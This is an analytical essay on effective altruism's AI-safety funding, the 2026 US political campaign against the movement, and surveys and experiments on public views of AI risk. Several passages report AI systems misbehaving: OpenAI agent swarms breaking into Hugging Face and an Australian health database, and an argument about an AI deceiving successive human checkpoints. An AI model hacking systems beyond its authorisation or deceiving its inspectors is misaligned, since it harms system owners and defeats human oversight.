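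### Who pays for AI safety

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) accepts that buying bednets is a good use of money but argues that the movement has mostly stopped funding such work. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, the movement's dominant funder, awarded about $840 million in grants. Nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. According to the article, much of the AI money supports conferences, think tanks and fellowships for a small, privileged subculture around the tech industry.

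These figures cover one funder, so they leave out what other donors give to global health through GiveWell. They also don't establish whether the grants were wasteful, because someone who thinks there is a serious chance of extinction would expect most of the money to go to preventing it, and researchers have to be paid. Jacobin therefore tests the spending against the funder's own rule of choosing problems that are important, neglected and tractable, where "tractable" means that more money would help solve them. It argues that nobody has a robust technical plan for making AI safe, and that AI safety is not neglected when Anthropic, which it calls a leading safety organization, has opened a share offering that values the company at around $1.5 trillion.

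The objection about tractability is strong, although the lack of a plan could also be a reason to pay people to look for one. The objection about neglect is weaker, because investors value Anthropic for the products it sells. Jacobin itself argues that much safety research has made AI more powerful without making it safe. If so, a trillion-dollar AI company may be evidence that safety is more neglected than ever.

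Concentrated funding also makes agreement among safety researchers weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. A funder that thinks AI is dangerous will naturally fund people who agree, so a survey of its grantees would find widespread alarm whether or not the alarm was justified. This can happen even if no one is corrupt and everyone says what they believe. The remedy is to give more weight to researchers who have no connection with the funder, and to results that anyone can check.

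### Objections on the merits

Many of the movement's critics also make arguments that do not rely on association. The philosopher Alice Crary, in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), argues that its methods favor help whose effects are easy to measure over political work on the institutions that keep people poor. She traces this to the movement's philosophy, which asks people to judge from a detached point of view. Crary thinks this makes them miss injustices that only people who understand a situation from the inside can see. Effective altruists reply that they would fund political change if it did more good. Crary answers that their way of measuring good is biased against such change from the start. This disagreement is about moral aims and methods, and either side could be right whatever the truth about AI.

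AlgorithmWatch makes a related objection to longtermism. It argues that talk of a distant AGI draws attention away from the harm automated systems do now, which suits the companies that sell them. In the essay *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna, the research director of Gebru's institute, advises people who hear about the promise or threat of AGI to ask which social problems the speaker wants to cover up. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on Gebru and Torres's account of the bundle but adds an objection that doesn't depend on it, which is that companies' safety policies call for action if a model poses certain dangers, but harm to Black and other marginalized people is not one of them.

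The philosophers Torben Swoboda, Risto Uuk and colleagues examined this "distraction" argument and two others in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The distraction argument is about priorities, so it could succeed even if the risk of extinction were real. It also rests on a testable claim, that worry about extinction reduces concern about present harms. One of the other two, the argument from human frailty, is that the real danger comes from people who misuse AI or make mistakes with it, rather than from the machines themselves.

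The third argument, which bears directly on the AI risk claim, is that an AI would have to pass through many stages before it could destroy humanity, and people could intervene at each of them. If there were five checkpoints and each independently stopped 90% of dangerous systems, only 1 in 100,000 would get through. But a system that had learned to deceive the first set of inspectors might well deceive the rest. If every system that passed the first checkpoint also passed the others, 1 in 10 would get through. A critic can investigate how far the checkpoints would fail together by studying AI and its overseers, without knowing anything about effective altruism.

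*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges a leading argument for the claim that AI is dangerous, which is that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to seek power. If this argument fails, the paper adds, the case for longtermism also becomes weaker, since many longtermists consider AI the greatest threat to humanity this century. Poverty and climate change would then look like relatively better causes. An objection like this can give the movement a factual reason to change its priorities, which information about its parties could not do.

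### How advocates use association

People who warn about AI also discredit their opponents by association. Some dismiss Andreessen's optimism because he invests in AI companies. Others point out that accelerationism owes its name partly to the philosopher Nick Land, who later wrote an attack on democracy called *The Dark Enlightenment*. Andreessen's investments are a reason to check his claims, just as Coefficient Giving's grants are a reason to check the claims of the researchers it pays. But Land's politics have no bearing on whether faster AI progress would cure diseases, and Huxley's have no bearing on whether AI could escape control.

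The replies to Gebru and Torres have the same fault in places. *Against TESCREALISM* objects to smears, but likens people who use the acronym to opponents of democracy and to those who blame moderate Muslims for terrorism. It also spends most of its length on a single poor article in the *Washington Spectator* that linked the bundle with Russian nationalism, which unfairly treats that article as representative of the acronym's other users. Brennan's essay is more careful, but gives several paragraphs to Torres's wish to slow or stop technological innovation and what this would mean for premature babies who need ventilators. That may be an excellent reason to reject Torres's program, but it does not defend the manor house.

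## The campaign against effective altruism in US politics in 2026

In September 2026, days after the heads of several AI companies called for slower progress, officials in the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. Since early 2025, the administration and its allies had been questioning the motives of people who warn about AI, and they had gradually come to blame effective altruists.

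### Money and motives before September

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he also suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors.

That November David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's AI czar, blamed effective altruists instead. He argued that Americans distrust AI because of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups that effective altruist billionaires fund (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organizations that favor strict regulation or a moratorium. She traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, mainly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, through Open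 Philanthropy. As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

The funding is real, and it is a good reason not to count hundreds of organizations as independent opinions. But the poll is poor evidence that the money caused the distrust, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticize a technology their government promotes. Sacks would need to show that public opinion worsened when or where the donors spent their money. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

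In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the military's use of the company's models. Common Dreams reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted access for every lawful purpose, called Anthropic's terms of service "defective altruism", and ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. His pun linked the contract dispute to the effective altruism movement.

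Some of Trump's supporters were also worried about AI, which made it harder to present the worry as left-wing. In May more than 60 of them, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. The letter came from Humans First, a group led by Amy Kremer, who had helped organize the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that the group grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety and that its early funding came from Open Philanthropy. Some Trump allies suspected that it was a front. Kremer answered that Moskovitz had given the center nothing for several years, that Humans First had become independent before she joined, and that she didn't know who he was.

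The group's origins help show whether it is a grassroots conservative movement. Readers can judge its proposal largely without knowing those origins, by reading the letter and considering whether the government should approve AI models.

The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, put the movement's spending at $5.9 billion over six years, almost six times Weiss-Blatt's figure. But its total included left-of-center political causes and general grantmaking. Six years of Coefficient Giving's grants to all causes, at the 2025 rate, would come to only about $5 billion, so the $5.9 billion almost certainly includes a lot of money that had nothing to do with AI.

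### The events of September

In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, gives two of Amodei's reasons: AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and a July attack in which a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

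US technology stocks fell on September 14 because investors feared a slowdown would reduce spending on AI. Shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips that run most advanced models, fell 3.4%, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

Trump spent that day posting about AI, calling efforts to limit it part of a "SICK conspiracy" and writing that the only guardrail it needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) quotes a post in which he called fears of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and compared them to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic.

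The same day, Trump called Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience, and he again called the whole thing a hoax. He said the resistance to AI was playing into the hands of people who did not want AI to happen, and that these could be "political people" or China. Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, reports that Huang dismissed predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science", but praised Coxon's courage and said companies that felt out of control should pause or slow down.

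The Defense Department's @DoWCTO account then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X and promised that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT" (reproduced in Gold, 2026, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks, who had left his post as czar but still advised Trump, and the other hosts of the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and with competition from open-source AI.

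Trump himself does not seem to have named effective altruism. In the posts and remarks that these reporters quote, he attacks Democrats, AI executives and a supposed conspiracy. Scribner attributes the criticism of the movement to the Defense Department, Michael and Sacks. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, writes that Trump decried "the techbro creed", which may be shorthand for his officials' criticism.

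The following week, a memo began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author was a Trump political adviser who did not work at the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and possible machine minds over Americans. The memo also covered abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried. It named Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who had built the movement's network, but did not directly connect Amodei with those subjects. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against him meeting Trump because, as one of them put it, "Dario's a little too weird".

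### Sorting the statements

| Statement | Speaker | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| "The robots will not be taking over" | Trump | Absurdity: a denial without a reason |
| Fear of AI is a hoax like the Russia investigation | Trump | Association with other claims he rejects |
| Predictions of the end of the world are "not grounded in science" | Huang | Absurdity, unless he says what science would require |
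| "Americanism, not effective altruism" | Defense Department | Association |
| AI safety comes from a "dystopian" ideology | Michael | Association |
| A "Doomer Industrial Complex" pays for the warnings | Sacks | Association, through money |
| Slowing down would give China the lead | Trump and officials | Merits |
| AI companies want rules that crush competitors | Vance | Merits, as an objection to the rules |
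| The government already has the powers it needs | Trump | Merits |

Calling something a hoax accuses somebody of lying, which is a stronger charge than calling it absurd and needs its own evidence. The comparison with the Russia investigation provides none, though it may persuade people who already think that investigation was a hoax. Trump has also called climate change a hoax, so someone who accepts that the climate is warming learns from the label only that he rejects both claims.

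Michael's remark is an example of the genetic fallacy if he meant it as a reason to think AI is safe. An ideology can make people too ready to believe in a danger, so it is fair to give less weight to their claims when others would have to take them on trust. But anyone could see that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, whatever their ideology. Amodei's worry about the internet was also narrower than the claim that AI could destroy humanity, so even a good argument against that claim would not have answered his worry.

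"Americanism, not effective altruism" can also express a serious moral disagreement. Many effective altruists give a stranger abroad the same weight as a neighbor, and they send much of their money to poor countries because a dollar often does more good there. One can reasonably answer that a private donor may do this but a government has special duties to its own citizens. This is a good objection to running the Defense Department like a global charity, but it is not a reason to dismiss AI risk. A machine that killed everyone would kill Americans too, so a government that cared only about its citizens would still want to prevent that.

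### The arguments on the merits

The argument about China is the most serious. If the United States slows down alone, China may build the same systems first and gain whatever military and economic advantage they bring. Americans would then face most of the danger and have less influence over how anyone managed it. A treaty could in principle solve this, but each side would have to verify the other's compliance, which is harder for training runs than for missile silos because training runs are easier to hide.

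Whether slowing down reduces the risk of disaster depends on how likely it is to let China take the lead. To use invented numbers, suppose that a rushed American program has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, a careful one has a 4% chance, and a Chinese program that took the lead would have a 15% chance. If slowing down gives China a 30% chance of taking the lead, the total risk is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 15%, or 7.3%, which is lower than the 10% risk of rushing. If it gives China a 60% chance, the total is 10.6%, and slowing down makes disaster more likely. A defender of the race can add that Chinese dominance would be bad even without a disaster, so Americans should accept a smaller chance of being overtaken.

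A person who puts the chance of disaster near zero in every case sees only the harm of losing the lead. The decision is then easy, which is why the argument about China sounds so conclusive when the danger is called a "hoax". Anyone who thinks the danger may be real has to estimate how likely China is to overtake the US and whether the two governments could agree to slow down together. Altman wrote that AI companies would need their government's help with this sort of international coordination. Trump rejected an international slowdown and claimed that President Xi had just ruled out holding AI back in China, but Stan notes that Trump did not say where Xi had done so.

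Vance's suspicion about competitors also has a respectable basis in economics. If every new model needs a $20 million safety review, a company with sales of $50 billion can easily afford it, but a startup with $10 million in the bank will have to close. Rules that make developers responsible for what others do with a downloaded model could eliminate free models that compete with paid ones. A large company could therefore profit from regulation even if its warnings were true. It makes sense to ask who a proposed rule would burden most. Slowing only the most advanced models burdens the leaders and gives others time to catch up, but a freeze on everyone would protect the leaders' position.

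Trump's question about bankruptcy starts from the opposite assumption to Vance's argument, so critics cannot consistently use both about the same rule. If regulation would ruin the companies, their leaders cannot be asking for it to get rich, and the request is better evidence that they are sincere. For example, if executives who believed in the danger would ask for ruinous rules 20% of the time, and executives who did not would ask 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 20. If the rules would protect their profits, so that even the unbelievers would ask 10% of the time, the ratio would be only 2. In both cases, the request is evidence that the executives believe in the danger, but they could be sincere and still be wrong.

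Huang has made a related point about cybersecurity, asking at a Goldman Sachs conference "What better way to create demand than to create a problem". That is a fair question for anyone who sells protection, but Nvidia has the opposite incentive, to play down problems, because it would sell fewer chips if AI companies slowed down.

Finally, KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* reports Trump's claim that the government already has the tools to regulate and prosecute AI companies. He has a point, since hacking and fraud are illegal whether a person or a machine carries them out, and his administration had shown that it could act against Anthropic without a new law. More rules might add costs with little benefit. But prosecution comes after the fact, so it is poorly suited to irreversible harm. Protection that depends on one president also lasts only until the next election.

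Platformer reports that a new frontier model led some officials who had sneered at AI safety in early 2025 to reconsider. The column discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic, which is a reason to check its claims about the company.

### How effective altruists replied

Abi Olvera wrote on October 8 that the public was judging the movement by its loudest minority, which would be a weak man argument. Among the movement's work, Olvera lists malaria prevention, early funding for campaigns to build more housing, and support for banning the pesticides that people in poor farming countries often use to kill themselves. Such bans cut suicides in Sri Lanka by about 70%. She writes that most AI safety researchers she knows work on narrow subjects such as computer chips and cybersecurity, and that the movement's co-founder William MacAskill found the arguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone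 Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, disappointing.

Olvera also makes an accusation that would help the critics if it were true. She thinks that more of the people who sound certain of doom privately believe in a real but smaller chance, and project certainty to spur others to act. Anyone who does this deserves less trust about probabilities. But her only evidence is her impression from many conversations, and her complaint addresses only part of the campaign. Trump called the risk a hoax, which contradicts moderates who might put it at 10% as well as people who might put it at 90%.

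Peter Singer replied on October 20 with *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer 2026). He wrote that he was not an "AI doomer" and that AI could go well. He contrasted the lives the movement has saved with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which he blames for hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. This is a strong answer to people who call effective altruists inhumane. He also noted that Trump was very unpopular while most people who knew the movement's ideas approved of it, but popularity cannot show that either side is right about AI. He called the White House memo "internal", although its author was an outsider.

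His best argument about AI was that effective altruists had warned a decade earlier that it might not do what people wanted, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Australian government health database. Those events are evidence for that warning, but much weaker evidence for the movement's warning about extinction, because an agent that can break into a database may still be easy to switch off.

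### Who kept the label

Anthropic had been moving away from effective altruism before the campaign began. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told *Wired*, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape the character of the company's models, said the movement was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he is not a member. Curi and Caputo report these statements alongside the memo's claim that the company and the movement form an "Anthropic knot", and mention that Daniela Amodei's husband once led an AI safety philanthropy.

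Both accounts can be accurate. Effective altruism has no membership list, so a person can have friends, investors and a spouse in the movement and still reject its name. Those ties matter to someone asking whether Anthropic's outside advisers are independent of the company. The label "effective altruist" adds little to the answer, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public has an obvious reason to drop a label that the White House dislikes.

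In the statement Roytburg quotes, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson responded to Sacks without defending effective altruism, saying that technology had drastically improved human well-being, that AI also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Singer, by contrast, wrote proudly of the movement he had helped to launch. Olvera complained that much of the movement was not speaking up. This silence may have been prudent, but it meant that the public heard mostly from the movement's enemies and its most alarmed members.

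### After September

In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) interprets the campaign as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it led to legislation. The movement was an easy target because a 2024 survey had found that 70% of its members were left-leaning, 75% were white and most were male. Forlini also notes that worry about AI seemed to grow during the campaign.

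On November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress. That month, the publication Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. If so, the attacks on effective altruism, which many voters had barely heard of, are unlikely to have decided much either.

The criticism continued from both sides after the election. On November 23 Jacobin reported an uproar after Manifund, an effective altruist fundraising body, decided to hire Caroline Ellison for its administrative staff. Ellison had run Bankman-Fried's trading firm and was convicted of fraud. On December 6 the conservative site Townhall published a column by Atwell (2026), *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism*. By then some critics disliked the movement for obstructing the AI industry and others for being too close to it, so you could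 infer very little about someone's view of AI from their dislike of effective altruism.

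## What surveys and experiments show about AI risk and effective altruism

The slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" can turn people against AI safety only if they know, or think they know, what effective altruism is, and few Americans do. Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities, a research organization with close ties to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 US adults for a project called Pulse. It estimated that 12% of adults would claim to have heard of effective altruism. But about 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented to catch people who tick anything that sounds plausible.

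### How many people know the label

The researchers therefore asked people who said they understood the term to explain it. An explanation passed a loose test if it hinted at the movement's main ideas. It passed a strict test if it clearly described one of them, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or work, or mentioned someone associated with the movement. Among adults, 1–2% passed the loose test and under 1% passed the strict one. Fewer people claimed to know "longtermism" (5%) than the invented term, and about as many recognized William MacAskill or Nick Bostrom as recognized a made-up name. Far more people (20%) recognized Sam Bankman-Fried.

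Surveys without such checks give much higher figures. YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, a reply on the movement's forum, cites an earlier survey of 6,130 people in which 19% claimed to know the term but only 2.6% seemed to know it after the strictest checks.

In 2025, 2% of adults knew the effective altruism label. Even if an attack on it had made all of them stop worrying about AI, the share of worried adults in a national poll would have fallen by at most two points, which is within the usual margin of error.

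An attack can also introduce people to the term "effective altruism". Someone who first saw it in the Defense Department's post was told only that it was the opposite of Americanism. Rethink Priorities planned a third wave of its Pulse survey for later in 2025 but does not seem to have published it, so there is no comparable figure for how many people know the term now.

Few people knew of effective altruism in 2025, and awareness was highest among people aged 25 to 45, people with high incomes, and those who had attended elite universities. Congressional offices, newspapers and AI companies hire many people like this, so an attack could matter a great deal in Washington without affecting public opinion. The anonymous adviser's memo about shrimp and families circulated in the White House, where readers were much more likely than the average voter to have met an effective altruist.

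### What people think of the movement

Among people who knew of effective altruism in 2025, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively, but these figures are based on only about 56 people, 1% of the 5,600 surveyed. Singer, relying on an article in *The Economist*, wrote in October 2026 that most people familiar with the movement's tenets supported it. Pulse had found much the same a year and a half earlier. People often learn about a movement because its ideas appeal to them, so this majority is a poor guide to how everyone else would react.

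Pulse gave respondents who had not heard of effective altruism a short description of it. The description presented effective altruists as people who use evidence to work out how to do the most good, for instance by comparing what charities achieve per dollar, and who mostly support work on global poverty, factory farming, and long-term risks such as AI. Of these respondents, 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral, and 7% responded negatively. Mentioning AI did not make the movement sound ridiculous to most people, but a critic would have described it differently, probably mentioning Bankman-Fried at the start.

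Half of Republicans responded positively to the description, compared with 67% of Democrats. In the survey's first wave, in summer 2024, 59% of Republicans had responded positively, according to Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*. The movement's ideas had therefore become less popular among Republicans well before Trump's officials attacked it by name.

The FTX fraud gives some idea of how much an association can hurt a movement. Among people who passed the strict test in 2025, those who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. In the 2024 wave, nine people mentioned FTX when they explained what effective altruism was, and all nine disliked the movement. They were more than half of the people who knew of the movement and disliked it.

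The fraud may well have caused their dislike, although people who follow financial scandals could also be more critical for other reasons. *Pulse 2024* reports that 38% of those who passed the strict test disliked the movement, compared with 22% of those who passed the loose one. Anyone who mentioned FTX automatically passed the strict test, which exaggerated the effect and helps explain this gap. All of these ratings concern the movement, and someone can dislike effective altruism because of FTX and still think AI is dangerous.

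### Does the public find AI risk absurd?

Most Americans do not seem to find AI risk absurd. In the Pulse survey, about 2,800 people rated their agreement with statements about AI on a scale from −3 to +3. Elsey and Moss (2025), in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, report an average of 1.2 for the view that AI poses significant danger and −0.3 for the view that developers should speed up to gain AI's benefits. But it is easy to agree with a statement in a survey, and 56% of adults said they worried about AI's effects only a little or not at all.

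By the autumn of 2026, concern about AI was widespread. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two weeks after Trump called fears of AI a hoax, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, but they were much more worried that people would use it to harm others. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that 64% held this view, 27% thought the pace about right, and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, the administration's best argument against slowing down.

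Republicans shared much of this concern. On September 15 and 16, just after Trump's posts, pollsters asked 1,007 likely voters, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Respondents could choose safety, innovation or not sure. According to *Trump and AI* (2026), the one-page summary of results, 76% of all respondents chose safety and 12% chose innovation, compared with 73% and 18% of Republicans.

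The summary doesn't name a sponsor, which calls for some caution because sponsors choose the questions and can withhold results they dislike. But other pollsters found something similar. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that most registered voters in a Fox News poll in May put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, October 2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations.

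The word "safety" makes the September result less informative about AI risk than it looks. A parent worried about chatbots and a driver worried about self-driving trucks would both choose safety, even if they had never thought about extinction. The word also doesn't suggest any tradeoff, and far fewer people might choose it if the question mentioned a three-year delay to a cancer drug. The same problem affects *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation. It found that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but it is hard to think of a reason to oppose one.

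*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and included AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely. Voters who thought extinction likely were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a top issue.

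Some of these voters may think that extinction is centuries away or that no politician can prevent it. Others may have ticked "likely" without much thought. A survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025 suggests that many people answer each question without considering their other answers. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If the headline is accurate, at least one person in ten must have thought both this and that AI will destroy humanity. The two beliefs are compatible, because people could start a nuclear war with a machine that isn't very intelligent, but most accounts of AI risk depend on a very intelligent one.

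Absurdity may also affect what people do about a claim more than whether they say they believe it. Jain's findings about voters fit Yudkowsky's suspicion that people discuss the end of the world as calmly as they would a film, but they also fit the other explanations. A better test would ask people to give up something, such as money or an hour of their time, and compare their responses to AI and to another danger they considered equally likely.

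### Did the political campaign change opinion?

These polls cannot show whether the attacks of September 2026 reduced concern about AI. The pollsters asked different questions before and after the attacks, so their figures do not show a trend. Even if they had repeated a question, the answers would be hard to interpret, because Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown came in the same weeks as the attacks. If those two events raised concern by six points and the attacks lowered it by four, a pollster would find a rise of two and might wrongly conclude that the attacks had not reduced concern.

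The best reason to think they could still work is that many Republicans had not made up their minds. In the September 15–16 poll, 77% of them approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, while 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. People who trust a politician and have no firm opinion on a subject often adopt the politician's view once they learn it.

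Climate change shows how large a partisan division can become. In the 2024 wave of Pulse, Democrats rated its importance at 8.7 out of 10 and Republicans at 5.8. The gap on AI risk was much smaller, closer to the gap on cancer research. A large gap on AI risk in a later wave would be easy to notice, but it would not prove that the label "effective altruism" had caused it, because Republicans might be following Trump.

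### Tests of messages

An experiment can separate causes that a poll cannot, because it gives different messages to randomly chosen people. Pulse included something close to a small experiment. Half of those who rated the statements about AI saw one expressing concern about present problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations. The other half saw a version that put these problems ahead of more speculative harms. The first version's average rating was 1.4, and the second's was 1.0.

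Playing down extreme risks as speculative therefore seems to have made the message less popular. Some people may have agreed that the risks were speculative but disliked having to choose. But people who agreed with the comparison also tended to agree that AI poses significant danger, which would be surprising if they had understood the comparison as dismissing that danger. Elsey and Moss think the public tends to worry about AI in general, unlike the activists who compete over which worry should come first.

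In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw concern away from AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more.

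This is good evidence against one form of the distraction argument, the claim that hearing about extinction makes people care less about discrimination or misinformation. It doesn't test another form, which is that discussion of extinction takes up limited newspaper space and legislative time that would otherwise go to other subjects. That could happen even if people remained just as concerned about those subjects. To test it, researchers would have to study what editors and legislators do.

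The experiments are also some evidence against the idea that people automatically reject AI risk as absurd. If most people did, headlines about catastrophe should have had no effect or made them more skeptical. But a newspaper gives its headlines some credibility, and the same words might have been less persuasive from someone shouting them on the street.

### The Harvard event

People may react differently to a full argument than to a headline they read in seconds. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One objection was that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The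 audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Each person chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to stop them. The table groups the results by how much people had already heard about the subject and omits the one person who had heard nothing.

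| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The 60% figure represents nine people. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 for this group, which compares two hypotheses. If each person who changed their answer were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of nine rises and no falls would be 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512. If everyone who changed were certain to go up, the chance would be 1. But the researchers chose the second hypothesis after seeing the results, because it fits them best, and a hypothesis chosen this way always fits at least as well as a coin toss. The ratio therefore overstates the evidence. Even a fair ratio would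 show only that the rises were not random, not what caused them.

Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the argument and how much from having just spent an hour with someone who believed it. The organizers could have created one by randomly assigning half the people who signed up to attend a week later and asking them the same questions twice before then. The survey was anonymous, which reduces the pressure to agree but doesn't remove it. Forty people answered only the first survey. If the people Soares failed to convince were more likely to skip the second, the average would be too high.

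The ranges also make some changes look bigger than they were. Someone who went from 59% to 61% moved up a range, which the researchers counted as a 20-point rise.

The event is even weaker evidence about absurdity, because the audience did not already find the claim absurd. They had chosen to hear a talk based on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and their median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range. Newcomers' answers were about as high as everyone else's. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median answer to a similar question was 5%. To test whether an argument can overcome a sense of absurdity, researchers would need to recruit people whose initial answers are below 1%.

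The same paper compares two surveys about the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the sentence. In 2024, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The surveys differ in other ways, but the gap is a reason not to assume that educated people have heard the argument and only less educated people laugh at it.

Soares both gave the talk and coauthored the paper, which is a fair reason to read the paper carefully. But he and Kestin list most of these weaknesses themselves, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The results are what one would expect if the talk had persuaded people, so they deserve some weight. They cannot show that what the talk persuaded people of is true, since Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot can also persuade people of a false conspiracy theory.

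### Weirdness points

Advocates have argued for years about how much strangeness an audience will tolerate. In 2014 Peter Hurford, who later cofounded Rethink Priorities and now uses the name Peter Wildeford, published *You Have a Set Amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend Them Wisely*. He argued that each odd belief or habit makes people less willing to listen to the next, so advocates should focus on their most important odd belief, keep quiet about the others, and dress normally. He also suggested that effective altruists loosen the links between their causes, so that someone put off by veganism might still give to charity. The White House memo of 2026 instead tied separate subjects together, mentioning shrimp, abortion and machine minds in an attack on people who worried about AI.

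In 1958 the psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed a similar idea, that members of a group earn "idiosyncrasy credit" by being competent and following the rules, which later lets them be different. He tested this by placing an actor in small groups of engineering students. The actor was usually right about the task, and he had more influence if he followed the group's rules at first and broke them later than if he broke them from the start. On this account, people can earn more points. Hinton, for example, can draw on decades of respected work when he talks about extinction.

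Soares gave nearly the opposite advice in 2025, in *A Case for Courage, When Speaking of AI Danger*. He argued that listeners pick up a speaker's attitude, so they will treat extinction as shameful if the speaker sounds ashamed to mention it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious problem. His evidence came mostly from his own conversations, and a confident speaker may remember the ones that went well.

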